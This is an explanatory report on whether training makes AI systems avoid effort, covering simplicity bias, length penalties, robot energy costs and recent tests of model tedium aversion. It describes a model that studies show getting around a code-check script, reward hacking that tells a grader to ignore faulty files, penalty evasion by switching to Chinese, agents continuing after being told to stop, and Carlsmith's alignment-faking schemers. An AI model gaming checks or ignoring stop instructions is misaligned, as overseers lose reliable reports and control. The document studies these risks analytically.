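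Such systems would have a reason to avoid waste, but they might still work extremely hard. Starlings fly when flying brings a larger net gain than walking. Similarly, a feral AI that spent a lot of computation to obtain even more would spread faster than one that did little. Human attempts to destroy these systems would add another selection pressure. Müller and colleagues compare such attempts to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them. The surviving systems would be those best at avoiding deletion, which might take much more effort than staying where they were.

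## Which solutions does training find easiest?

Training usually doesn't penalize an AI system for effort, but it still reaches some solutions sooner than others. A solution is easier for training to find if it takes less data and fewer updates to build into the weights. Researchers use the term inductive bias for a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

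In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof, but he was responding to small signals that his trainer gave without realising it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses Hans to introduce a similar problem in neural networks, which often pick up superficial cues. Such a cue is a shortcut, an easier way to score well without doing what the task's designers intended. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can do well by classifying the background, but this fails for a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

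### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strong this preference can be, using images made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other showed a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but their answers stayed the same when the vehicles were shuffled. They had learned nothing useful from the vehicles, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

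Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent and similar methods to find simple solutions. To define "simple" precisely, Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which each feature was a number. A single cut-off on a simple feature separated the two classes, while the classes alternated in five or seven bands along a complex feature, so a network needed several cut-offs. When the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, the network used only the simple one.

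In another test, the networks ignored complex features even though using them would have improved their score. The simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks again used the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Without that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly from the same amount of data. The easy solution was therefore worse even by the standard used in training. Shah and colleagues expect similar problems in other data, but they designed these data sets to make the effect easy to see.

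### A built-in Occam's razor

Simplicity bias also helps explain why networks learn anything useful. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that answer yes or no to a list of seven binary digits. There are 128 such lists, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, each of which assigns an answer to every list. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions came up before any training.

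A function's complexity, *K*, was measured by how far a computer could compress its 128 answers. Always answering "no" compresses to almost nothing, while a random string of answers hardly compresses at all. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), but the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, so the total probability of each level of complexity is roughly the same. For example, adding ten bits of complexity gives 1,024 times as many functions, each roughly 1,024 times less likely.

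This matters because training data never determine what a network should do with new inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 lists, which left 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 lists. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

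The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the network usually produced one. With this weaker bias, it generalised much worse on simple targets. Tests with images of digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern.

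The bias towards simple answers saved no computation, because every function in the main experiment ran on the same ten-layer network. Always answering "no" took as many multiplications as the most complicated function.

Researchers define simplicity in several ways that are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) points out. Shah and colleagues counted cut-offs, while Mingard and colleagues measured compressibility. The strength of the bias towards simplicity also depends on a network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which engineers built networks that favour complexity instead. It also cites a study of transformers, the design behind most language models, in which the bias was so extreme that the transformers failed to learn from some noisy data sets the researchers had constructed.

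### When does a complex solution become worth learning?

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose we want to send someone the correct labels for *N* photographs in as few bits as possible, and the other person already has the photographs. We can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections where the rule does badly. The total is

bits for the rule + *N* × average bits of correction per photograph.

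A crude rule is short but needs many corrections. A better rule takes more bits to describe, and is worth sending only if there are enough photographs. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which some photographers stamp their pictures with a watermark and mostly photograph one kind of bird:

| Rule based on | Bits for the rule | Correction per photograph | Total for 1,000 photographs | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
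|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Shape and watermarks | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

The background is the best rule up to 2,250 photographs, and the bird's shape is best from there to 40,000. Beyond that, the best rule is to memorise the watermarks, which will be useless or misleading with pictures from new photographers. More data can therefore remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complicated one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with colours and watermarks that partly revealed the answer. As they added data, the networks switched between features in the predicted order.

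Training doesn't always settle on the simplest rule. With trillions of tokens of text, it can settle on a very complicated solution if that solution predicts the text better. With less data, we should be suspicious of a simple rule that seems to solve a hard problem. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on something peculiar to the training data. The paper's remedy starts by training a deliberately small network. If that network can solve the problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

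### Why strong features come first

The compression theory predicts which solution wins but doesn't explain how gradient descent gets there. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the process for a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Take a network with two layers of weights. For each feature, let *s* be how strongly the feature is related to the correct output, and let *a* be how strongly the network currently responds to it. Training moves *a* towards *s* according to

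d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where *t* is time in units of the learning time constant (the inverse of the learning rate).

The factor *s* − *a* is the error that remains. The factor *a* appears because the two layers multiply each other, so changing a weight in one layer has little effect while the corresponding weight in the other is close to zero. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the error disappears. The time it takes to get from *a*₀ to *a*₁ is

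*t* = (1/2*s*) × ln[*a*₁(*s* − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(*s* − *a*₁))].

Suppose both features start at *a* = 0.001. A feature with *s* = 4 reaches 90% of its final value at about *t* = 1.3, and one with *s* = 1 at about *t* = 4.6. When the strong feature reaches 90%, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. A developer who stopped training then would have a network that hardly used the weak feature.

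This order comes from having more than one layer. In a single-layer network, the equation would be d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and both features would reach 90% at about *t* = 2.3. Saxe and colleagues' formula also roughly matched simulations of a nonlinear network, though they warn that the match probably depends on the task.

In this calculation the features don't interfere with each other, so the network eventually learns the weak feature, though later than the strong one. Many real networks may never fully learn the weak feature, because once the strong one fits the data, little error is left to drive further learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

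Networks that sort things into classes usually train on an error measure called cross-entropy, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. If *m* is the network's margin in favour of the right answer, an example's contribution to learning is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*^*m*). This is 0.5 when *m* = 0, but only about 0.0067 when *m* = 5. So once the strong feature has produced a margin of 5, the example contributes about 1/75 as much to learning any other feature as it did at the start.

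*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the effect with two groups of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point. When the groups were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal position, although a curved boundary would have stayed farther from the points. Longer training and several standard remedies didn't help, but penalising large outputs did, because it kept the network from becoming so confident that nothing was left to learn.

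The paper also proves that making the strong feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weak one. The proof covers two interacting features in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, but the effect also appeared in experiments with more realistic networks.

Starvation explains only part of what Shah and colleagues found. In their test with the unreliable simple feature, that feature was ambiguous in one example in ten, so the networks still had plenty of error to learn from on those examples. They got at least 98% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones, so they seem to have memorised many of the ambiguous cases instead of learning the complex features.

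### Reinforcement learning begins with existing habits

Reinforcement learning can also move from simple solutions to complex ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts this from theory and confirms it with an agent that moves around a grid. The agent's regret, the reward it missed by not acting optimally, fell in sudden steps as its strategy became more complex.

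A language model, however, begins reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original model's behaviour. The paper measured closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs.

In one study, researchers trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Even so, the models learned the new tasks through reinforcement learning with little effect on their other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, damaged those abilities more for the same improvement on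 the new tasks.

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only answers that the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under some simplifying assumptions, training ends at the model closest to the starting model that always succeeds. They haven't tested the effect on the largest models.

Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a coding agent patches errors one at a time in 30% of its attempts, fixes the faulty definition behind them in 10%, and fails in 60%. Both successful methods earn the same reward. The always-successful model closest to the original uses the two methods in the same 3:1 ratio, so it patches errors one at a time in 75% of its attempts and fixes the definition in 25%.

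Geodesic's toy models suggest that the imbalance can grow even larger. In the simplest of them, each method has one adjustable number, and the training update for a method is proportional to its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability. Two methods with equal rewards have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update and pulls further ahead. Applied to the coding agent, this rule gives the last column below:

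| Method | Before training | Closest model that always succeeds | Geodesic's rule, when 99% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch errors one at a time | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Fix the faulty definition | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| Fail | 60% | 0% | 1% |

The two calculations differ because they make different assumptions about how the weights control behaviour. The natural gradient, which corrects for this difference, would keep the ratio at three to one. In both calculations the agent mostly ends up with the method it already preferred, which here is the laborious one. If pretraining had given it the habit of looking for a common cause, the same process would have led it to the method that takes less work.

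Chance can also decide which method a model learns. When Geodesic simulated small batches, two methods that were equally good and equally common at the start often ended up far apart in frequency, and either could come out ahead. A method with a higher reward can overtake a more common one if training continues long enough. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts score 0.8 on average because the model can't solve every problem, while cheating always scores 1. A model that rarely cheats at the start first learns to work honestly, but further training eventually teaches it to cheat. Geodesic stresses that examples like these don't prove that language models behave the same way. Varied training may also weaken old habits, as it does in the model from *Physics of RL*.

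The pull towards the starting model appears mainly in behaviour, but it may also appear in the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this comes from rounding, because the usual number format can't record very small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a more precise format, they found no such unchanged weights, and performance stayed the same. But separate training runs from the same model, on different data, changed more of the same weights than chance would produce. Rounding doesn't explain this overlap, so the starting model does seem to influence where changes occur.

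### Would training favour simple, fast goals?

The studies so far concern methods and features, but a similar argument applies to goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a network that has learned to search through possible plans and pick the one that does best by some internal standard. That standard is the network's goal, and it may differ from the score developers used in training.

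Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so the agent could learn either "reach a door" or "reach something red", and pursuing either goal earns the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal would skilfully go to the wrong place. They argue that limits on description length and running time make such substitute goals more likely, because these limits favour goals that are short to specify and quick to evaluate. An agent can detect red from a few pixels, while recognising every kind of door requires a more complex procedure.

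In this example the simpler goal is also faster to evaluate, but simpler solutions can be slower. A description is often short because it leaves most of the computation until it is run. For example, "try every number in turn" is a very short method for finding the smallest prime factor of a 20-digit number, but it may need ten billion trials. A table of all the answers would give the result at once, but would be far too large to store.

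Running time also affects training differently from description length. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do in sequence before the next token, so it can't use methods that need more. Among the remaining methods, slowness matters only if it lowers the score.

This distinction is important for *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this plan, so training might produce a schemer with an unusually simple goal. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out why doing well in training now serves its long-term goal. Researchers have therefore suggested that simplicity favours schemers and speed counts against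 them.

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the difference may be quite small. A capable model already needs a detailed understanding of the world, including what its developers want, so it takes little extra information to make that its goal. If the rule that Mingard and colleagues found for functions also held for goals, which is a large assumption, a goal 3 bits simpler would be 8 times as likely, but one 0.1 bits simpler would be only about 7% more likely.

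The argument from speed depends on why slowness would be a disadvantage. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities: the extra reasoning might reduce the model's reward, or gradient descent might favour fast methods even when they earn no more reward. The first is plausible, but the effect may be weak. Suppose scheming takes 200 extra tokens and the limit is 100,000. The extra tokens make an attempt fail only if it would otherwise have used more than 99,800. If one attempt in 1,000 is that long, the success rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The loss would be larger if the reasoning distracted the model from its task, or if developers penalised every token.

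Experiments on simplicity don't provide evidence for the second possibility. The networks in Mingard's main experiment took the same time to compute every function, so speed can't explain their bias toward simple ones.

Simplicity bias therefore doesn't by itself make a model save effort. Suppose a coding agent reads every file before changing anything, which takes 50,000 tokens, when reading only the relevant files would take 5,000. If both methods finish within the limit and earn the same score, the bias doesn't favor switching to the shorter method, because reading every file is already a simple rule.

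## What happens when training charges for effort?

A length penalty gives training the steady push towards fewer tokens that it otherwise lacks. In the simplest version, the price per token is fixed:

score = success − price × tokens.

If training subtracts 0.001 from the score for every thousand tokens used, the coding agent that reads every file (50,000 tokens) loses 0.05, and one that reads only the relevant files (5,000 tokens) loses 0.005. The difference is small, but it favours the shorter method on every task, so the penalty supplies the premise that the argument from biology lacks under ordinary training.

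### What a price rewards

Suppose the agent has three ways to deal with a faulty program. Thorough work succeeds 90% of the time and takes 8,000 tokens. Quick but honest work succeeds 75% of the time and takes 2,000. The agent can also use a false shortcut, such as telling the checker to ignore the faulty files. This takes only 1,000 tokens and gets past the grader 85% of the time, although it repairs nothing. If passing is worth 1 and the price is *p* per thousand tokens, the average scores are:

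| Price per thousand tokens (*p*) | Thorough work (0.90 − 8*p*) | Quick work (0.75 − 2*p*) | False shortcut (0.85 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | **0.86** | 0.74 | 0.845 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.73 | **0.84** |
| 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.825** |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 | **0.80** |

Thorough work scores highest when training doesn't penalize tokens. It passes 5 percentage points more often than the shortcut but uses 7,000 more tokens, so the shortcut overtakes it at a penalty of 0.05/7, or about 0.007, per thousand tokens. Quick work overtakes thorough work at 0.15/6 = 0.025, but it never scores highest, because the shortcut passes more often and uses fewer tokens. A developer who raised the penalty to get quick, honest repairs would be rewarding cheating. The records might even look good, since token use would fall by almost 90% and the pass rate by only 5 points.

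With a better grader, the same effort penalty can have the intended effect. If the shortcut passed only 30% of the time, quick work would score best at any penalty between 0.025 and 0.375. Above 0.375, all three methods would score below zero, and the agent would score best by writing nothing.

### When shorter answers become worse answers

Developers often penalize effort only in successful attempts. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a version in which a correct answer scores 1 minus a penalty for its length, and a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length. In the example, exempting wrong answers would barely change the penalty rate at which the shortcut overtakes thorough work, raising it from about 0.007 to 0.008. But it removes the reward for failing quickly. If developers penalize wrong answers for length too, a model facing a problem it can't solve scores best by giving the shortest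 wrong answer it can.

The same paper reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which concerns a model that predicts search queries, notes that a short answer may mean either that the case was obvious or that the model guessed something popular without using the input. An exact target length is no better, because a model can reach it by repeating itself.

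In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics with a bonus for brevity on correct answers only. The original model solved 88.8% of the test problems and used an average of 5,553 tokens. One training run ended at 84.4%, with 59% fewer tokens. A second run, with the same reward but a different random start, ended at 59.6%, with an average of 591 tokens. When the researchers also made the score of wrong answers depend on their length, every run collapsed much as the second run had, even when that part of the reward was only a thirtieth as strong as the bonus.

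Part of the explanation is how GRPO, a common training method, compares attempts. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. In a group of two, if one attempt is right and the other wrong, their adjusted scores are +1 and −1. If both are right and one is ten tokens shorter, a length penalty gives them slightly different scores, which the adjustment again turns into +1 and −1. So when every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, a tiny penalty can have as much influence as the difference between right and wrong.

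Lee and colleagues prevented the collapse by reducing the pressure for brevity whenever accuracy fell. Their model then used 62% fewer tokens than the original, with about the same accuracy.

Models can also become brief without an explicit penalty for effort, as in the earlier example of deleting files. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on giving the right label, yet the model learned to go almost straight to the label, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

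### A price that falls as the work grows

A fixed penalty per token discourages long work even on tasks that need it, so some developers vary the penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a per-token penalty that is larger on easy problems than on hard ones, with difficulty estimated from how many of the model's attempts succeed.

The company Cursor took a different approach with Composer 2, a model for its coding tool. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty as

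*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

where *x* is the effort an attempt took, and *k* and *q* determine how the curve bends. Effort here is a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns. The tokens include those in the model's thinking, its tool calls, the tools' output and the final message.

As effort *x* increases, the penalty grows at a rate of (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which falls as *x* grows. For example, if *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the total penalty is 2 × (√(1 + *x*) − 1), so the first unit of effort adds 0.83 and the hundredth adds only 0.10. Cursor wanted the model to be quick on easy requests and to think for longer on hard ones. It chose this shape, reasoning that people notice a bit of extra effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

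Cursor found that such penalties led the model to work efficiently, for example by making several tool calls in parallel. An agent that needs to read five files can request them all in one turn instead of five, without skipping any work.

Counting many kinds of effort also makes the penalty harder to evade. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which MacDermott and colleagues penalised the number of words in a model's reasoning. The model learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words and the counter missed most of them. At one stage, Cursor's model unexpectedly began leaving long chains of thought in its code comments, though Cursor doesn't attribute this to the length penalty.

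### Does the saving spread?

If a length penalty produced a general tendency to save effort, it should appear in cases training didn't cover. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested this with English grammar. They had found that leading AI models use more rare word combinations than human writers, and suspected that training had favoured dense text. They couldn't retrain those models, so they used a small one to test whether a length penalty could have such an effect.

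The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. Most events allowed two correct versions that differed in length by one token, as with "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". A correct sentence scored 1, minus a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 per token. Nobody told the model to be brief or pointed out that it had a choice.

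In half of the runs, Clark and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from its original habits. They ran each combination three times, which made 24 runs in all. With this second penalty, the best possible balance between the two pressures is

ln(new odds of the short form) = ln(old odds) + *λ* × Δ/*β*,

where *λ* is the price per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved and *β* is the strength of the penalty for change. The experiment used *β* = 0.04. If the model originally chose each form half the time, a price of 0.01 would raise the short form's share to 56%, and a price of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. Without the penalty for change there is no such balance, and the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

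The results followed this pattern. With the penalty for change, the preference for short forms rose gradually as the token penalty increased. Without the penalty for change, every token penalty above zero made the preference almost absolute, and the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the sentence types it had trained on. With no token penalty, the preference ended up anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the run, so even a small token penalty was enough to settle a choice otherwise left to chance. People use both forms and choose between them according to context.

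Clark and colleagues then tested sentence types that had not appeared in training:

| Sentence type | Short and long forms | Tokens saved | Did the preference spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: "so" | so we could follow / so that we could follow | 1 | Yes |
| Near: "sure" | sure the door was locked / sure that the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| Far: possessive | the old house's roof / the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without the penalty for change |
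| Far: quantity | all the cookies / all of the cookies | 1 | No clear test, since the original model already preferred the short form |
| Far: purpose | to catch the train / in order to catch the train | 2 | No |
| Far: passive | a falling branch hit it / it was hit by a falling branch | Usually 2 | No |

The model had learned to leave out "that", including in new places, but it had not learned to save tokens wherever it could. A general preference for fewer tokens should have had its largest effect on the last two types, which offered the biggest savings, but it had no effect on them. The model was small and trained for only 500 steps on one narrow task, so a larger model with more varied training might generalise further.

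Lewis-Lim and colleagues did find that brevity spread well beyond the problems used in training. They trained three models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems and shortened their reasoning by cutting attempts off at a fixed limit, giving the model a target length, or rewarding attempts for being shorter than others at the same problem. Each method also shortened the models' reasoning on a test covering many other subjects. Reasoning briefly is a single habit that a model can apply to almost any question, whereas choosing the active voice and leaving out "that" are separate changes to its grammar.

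Saving effort sometimes made the models less reliable. Before it was trained with a target length, one model, Olmo 3, diagnosed diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level. Afterward, it did so in only 91% of its answers about these patients, and it also diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers about patients with normal glucose. When it answered the same question repeatedly, the share of answers that matched its most common one fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. On some other tasks, though, the models became more consistent after training.

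### Robots that move like animals

Engineers can directly penalize a robot for using energy, which makes robots a closer parallel to animals than language models are. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then tested it in the real world. The reward included a bonus for staying upright and deductions for missing the target speed and for the power the robot's motors used. It did not specify how the legs should move.

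The researchers trained a separate controller for each of three speeds. At 0.375 metres per second, the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9, it trotted, with diagonal pairs of legs moving together, and at 1.5, it bounced with a gait that resembled a gallop. Biologists compare animals of different sizes using the Froude number, *v*²/(*gh*), where *v* is speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is hip height. The robot's three gaits had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep. When the researchers removed the penalty for using energy, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, which wasted energy and could have burned out the motors.

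The balance between the parts of the reward matters as much as the energy penalty. At the lowest target speed, standing still loses 7.5 for missing the target and gains 7.5 for staying upright, so it scores 0. Walking at exactly the target speed scores 7.5 minus 0.04 for each watt the motors use, so it beats standing still below 187.5 watts. During training the robot first learned to stand still, and only then to move forward using a little more energy.

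A higher penalty on effort can make doing nothing the better choice, as it would for an agent that writes nothing to avoid a penalty on tokens. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) penalized a robot for the energy it used per distance travelled, and got a single controller that changed from walking to trotting as it sped up. When they made the penalty 1.5 times as strong, the robot stopped moving whenever they commanded a speed above 1.9 metres per second.

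The most recent work shows that a robot can save energy and still work harder where it needs to. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained robots to cross rough ground. Adding a penalty for energy use cut the energy used per unit of distance on flat ground by 76%, and replaced an energy-intensive bound with a trot. The robot lifted its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. In simulation, a robot trained without the penalty could handle slightly more difficult terrain. On a real course with two platforms and a ramp, however, the robot trained with the penalty succeeded in four attempts out of five, while the other failed all five.

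This selective effort depended on having a map of the terrain ahead. Without one, a robot trained with the penalty for energy use made much less progress and held one leg far out in front to detect obstacles by touch.

Penalizing energy use doesn't always produce the animal-like sequence of gaits that Fu and colleagues found. Kordos and colleagues' robot trotted at every speed. Animals may also change gait for reasons other than saving energy. *DeepTransition* (2023) studied simulated robots that had to cross gaps, and found that changing gait reduced the risk of falling on both flat and broken ground but didn't improve energy use on both. This suggests that avoiding falls may be the main reason animals change gait.

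### Saving energy by predicting

Brains seem to suppress signals they can predict and respond more strongly to surprises, an idea neuroscientists call predictive coding. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would learn to do this if it was trained only to save energy. They showed handwritten digits in numerical order to recurrent networks, whose units (artificial neurons) send signals back to one another.

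The training penalised the size of the total signal arriving at each unit, whether positive or negative. If an image sends a signal of 5 to a unit and the rest of the network sends nothing, the penalty is 5. If the rest of the network predicts the image and sends −4, the penalty is only 1. The networks learned to send these cancelling predictions. Some units came to carry predictions and others responded to unexpected digits, although nobody had designed these roles. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network could no longer use earlier digits to improve its predictions.

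The robots had a task that kept them moving, but these networks were trained only to save energy, and the easiest way to do that would have been to ignore the images. To prevent this, Ali and colleagues fixed the strength of the connections that brought the images in, so training could not weaken them.

Later studies extended the result. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, found similar properties in a network whose units send brief pulses, as real neurons do. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, gave a network a series of glimpses of a photograph, like those a person gets when their eyes move, along with the direction and distance of each movement. The network learned to predict and cancel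 the next glimpse. To do so, it kept track of where in the photograph it was looking, unlike networks trained to recognise objects.

The units that tracked position were more active than average, so the network used extra energy there to save more elsewhere. Disabling the 22 of its 4,096 units that most strongly tracked position clearly raised its energy use, while disabling 22 at random made no notable difference. Penalizing effort had led the network to do a little extra work to save more, as the coding agent did when it decided to write a tool.

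### Saving without wanting to save

A length penalty lowers the training score for effort, but the trained model need not give effort any negative weight of its own (the *c* of the earlier rule). Habits of writing briefly would earn the same score as an aim of saving tokens. Clark and colleagues' results fit habits better, since the model ignored the largest savings available in the new sentences. The model that switched to Chinese found an unexpected way to reduce its word count, but training rewarded the switch directly because word count was part of the score. The switch therefore tells us little about what the model would do if word count didn't affect its score.

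The difference is easiest to see in Fu and colleagues' robot. Its controller receives information about the robot's joints, tilt and foot contacts, its previous action, and conditions such as friction and load. It receives nothing about the battery, so it would save just as much energy if its power supply were unlimited. The earlier test of whether an agent values ease for its own sake was to offer it rest later in return for extra work now. The controller could not recognise such an offer. A language model could understand it, but none of these experiments included such an offer.

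## Do today's models avoid work?

Researchers have begun to let language models choose between more and less work, and have studied what agents do when a task turns out to be long or its result is hard to check. Models sometimes choose the shorter task or abandon a long one, but they also sometimes do many times more work than a task needs, or carry on after someone has told them to stop.

### Short tasks and long ones

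Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other, and then perform the version they chose. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. Most tasks came in five sizes, from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Each model made 30 choices at each size of each task, or 900 in all.

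The researchers compared tedious and creative tasks with the same output length, and found that models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. They call this tedium aversion. A preference for saving tokens would not explain the difference, because it would apply equally to both kinds of task.

The difference between tedious and creative tasks grew with the models' general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning, a result that could be due to chance. More capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones, while more capable models in the other group mainly chose shorter tedious tasks.

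A general dislike of effort would not lead a model to volunteer for twice as many crossword clues. Nor does it fit what the models did with "free time". Wang and colleagues gave each model 20 sessions with a terminal and access to the web, and told it to do whatever it liked for up to ten turns. A model could end a session whenever it wanted, but abler models used more turns and made more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weakest models got confused by the tools and quit early. (The study also describes models as seeking "leisure", by which it means a preference for questions that invite the reflective essays they write when left alone. Answering such a question isn't necessarily less work.)

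The models gave up nothing by choosing the shorter task, because they were told only to pick one and neither version was more useful to anybody. In that respect, the experiment resembles the one with two decks of cards. It doesn't show whether a model would accept a worse result to avoid tedious work, as we would expect from a model that weighed effort against results.

The tedious tasks also had right answers, unlike the creative ones. A model that gets each temperature right 99% of the time will get a whole list of 80 right about 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only about 20%. If training rewarded only perfect answers, the model could have learned to choose the shorter list because it was more likely to get every item right. Researchers could check this by giving the model a calculator, or by telling it that every correct item counts.

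Another possible reason the gap grows with capability is that more capable models pay more attention to what they are choosing. In the study's other experiments, several weaker models chose largely by which option came first. A model that always took the first option would pick the shorter version half the time, whatever the task, so it would seem to have no aversion to tedium.

Wang and colleagues had no access to models that had only been pretrained, so they couldn't tell at which stage of training the preference arose. They measured effort in tokens, for lack of a better measure, and did not run the same test on people. The models may also have recognised that they were in an experiment, although it is hard to see which choice would have seemed right to them.

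### From 10 errors to 258

Another experiment varied the amount of work in a task much like the cleanup with 400 errors. Researchers asked Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't write out its reasoning, to add a small file to a program and save the change. The model first had to write a script that would check the code and block the change if it found errors. The program already contained errors, and the researchers told the model to fix any that came up. It could fix them, get around the check, or give up.

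The researchers ran the task 100 times with each number of errors:

| Outcome, out of 100 runs | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the change honestly | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Saved it by getting around the check | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Gave up | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Gave up without trying any repairs | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| Median steps before giving up | 56 | 20 | 17 |

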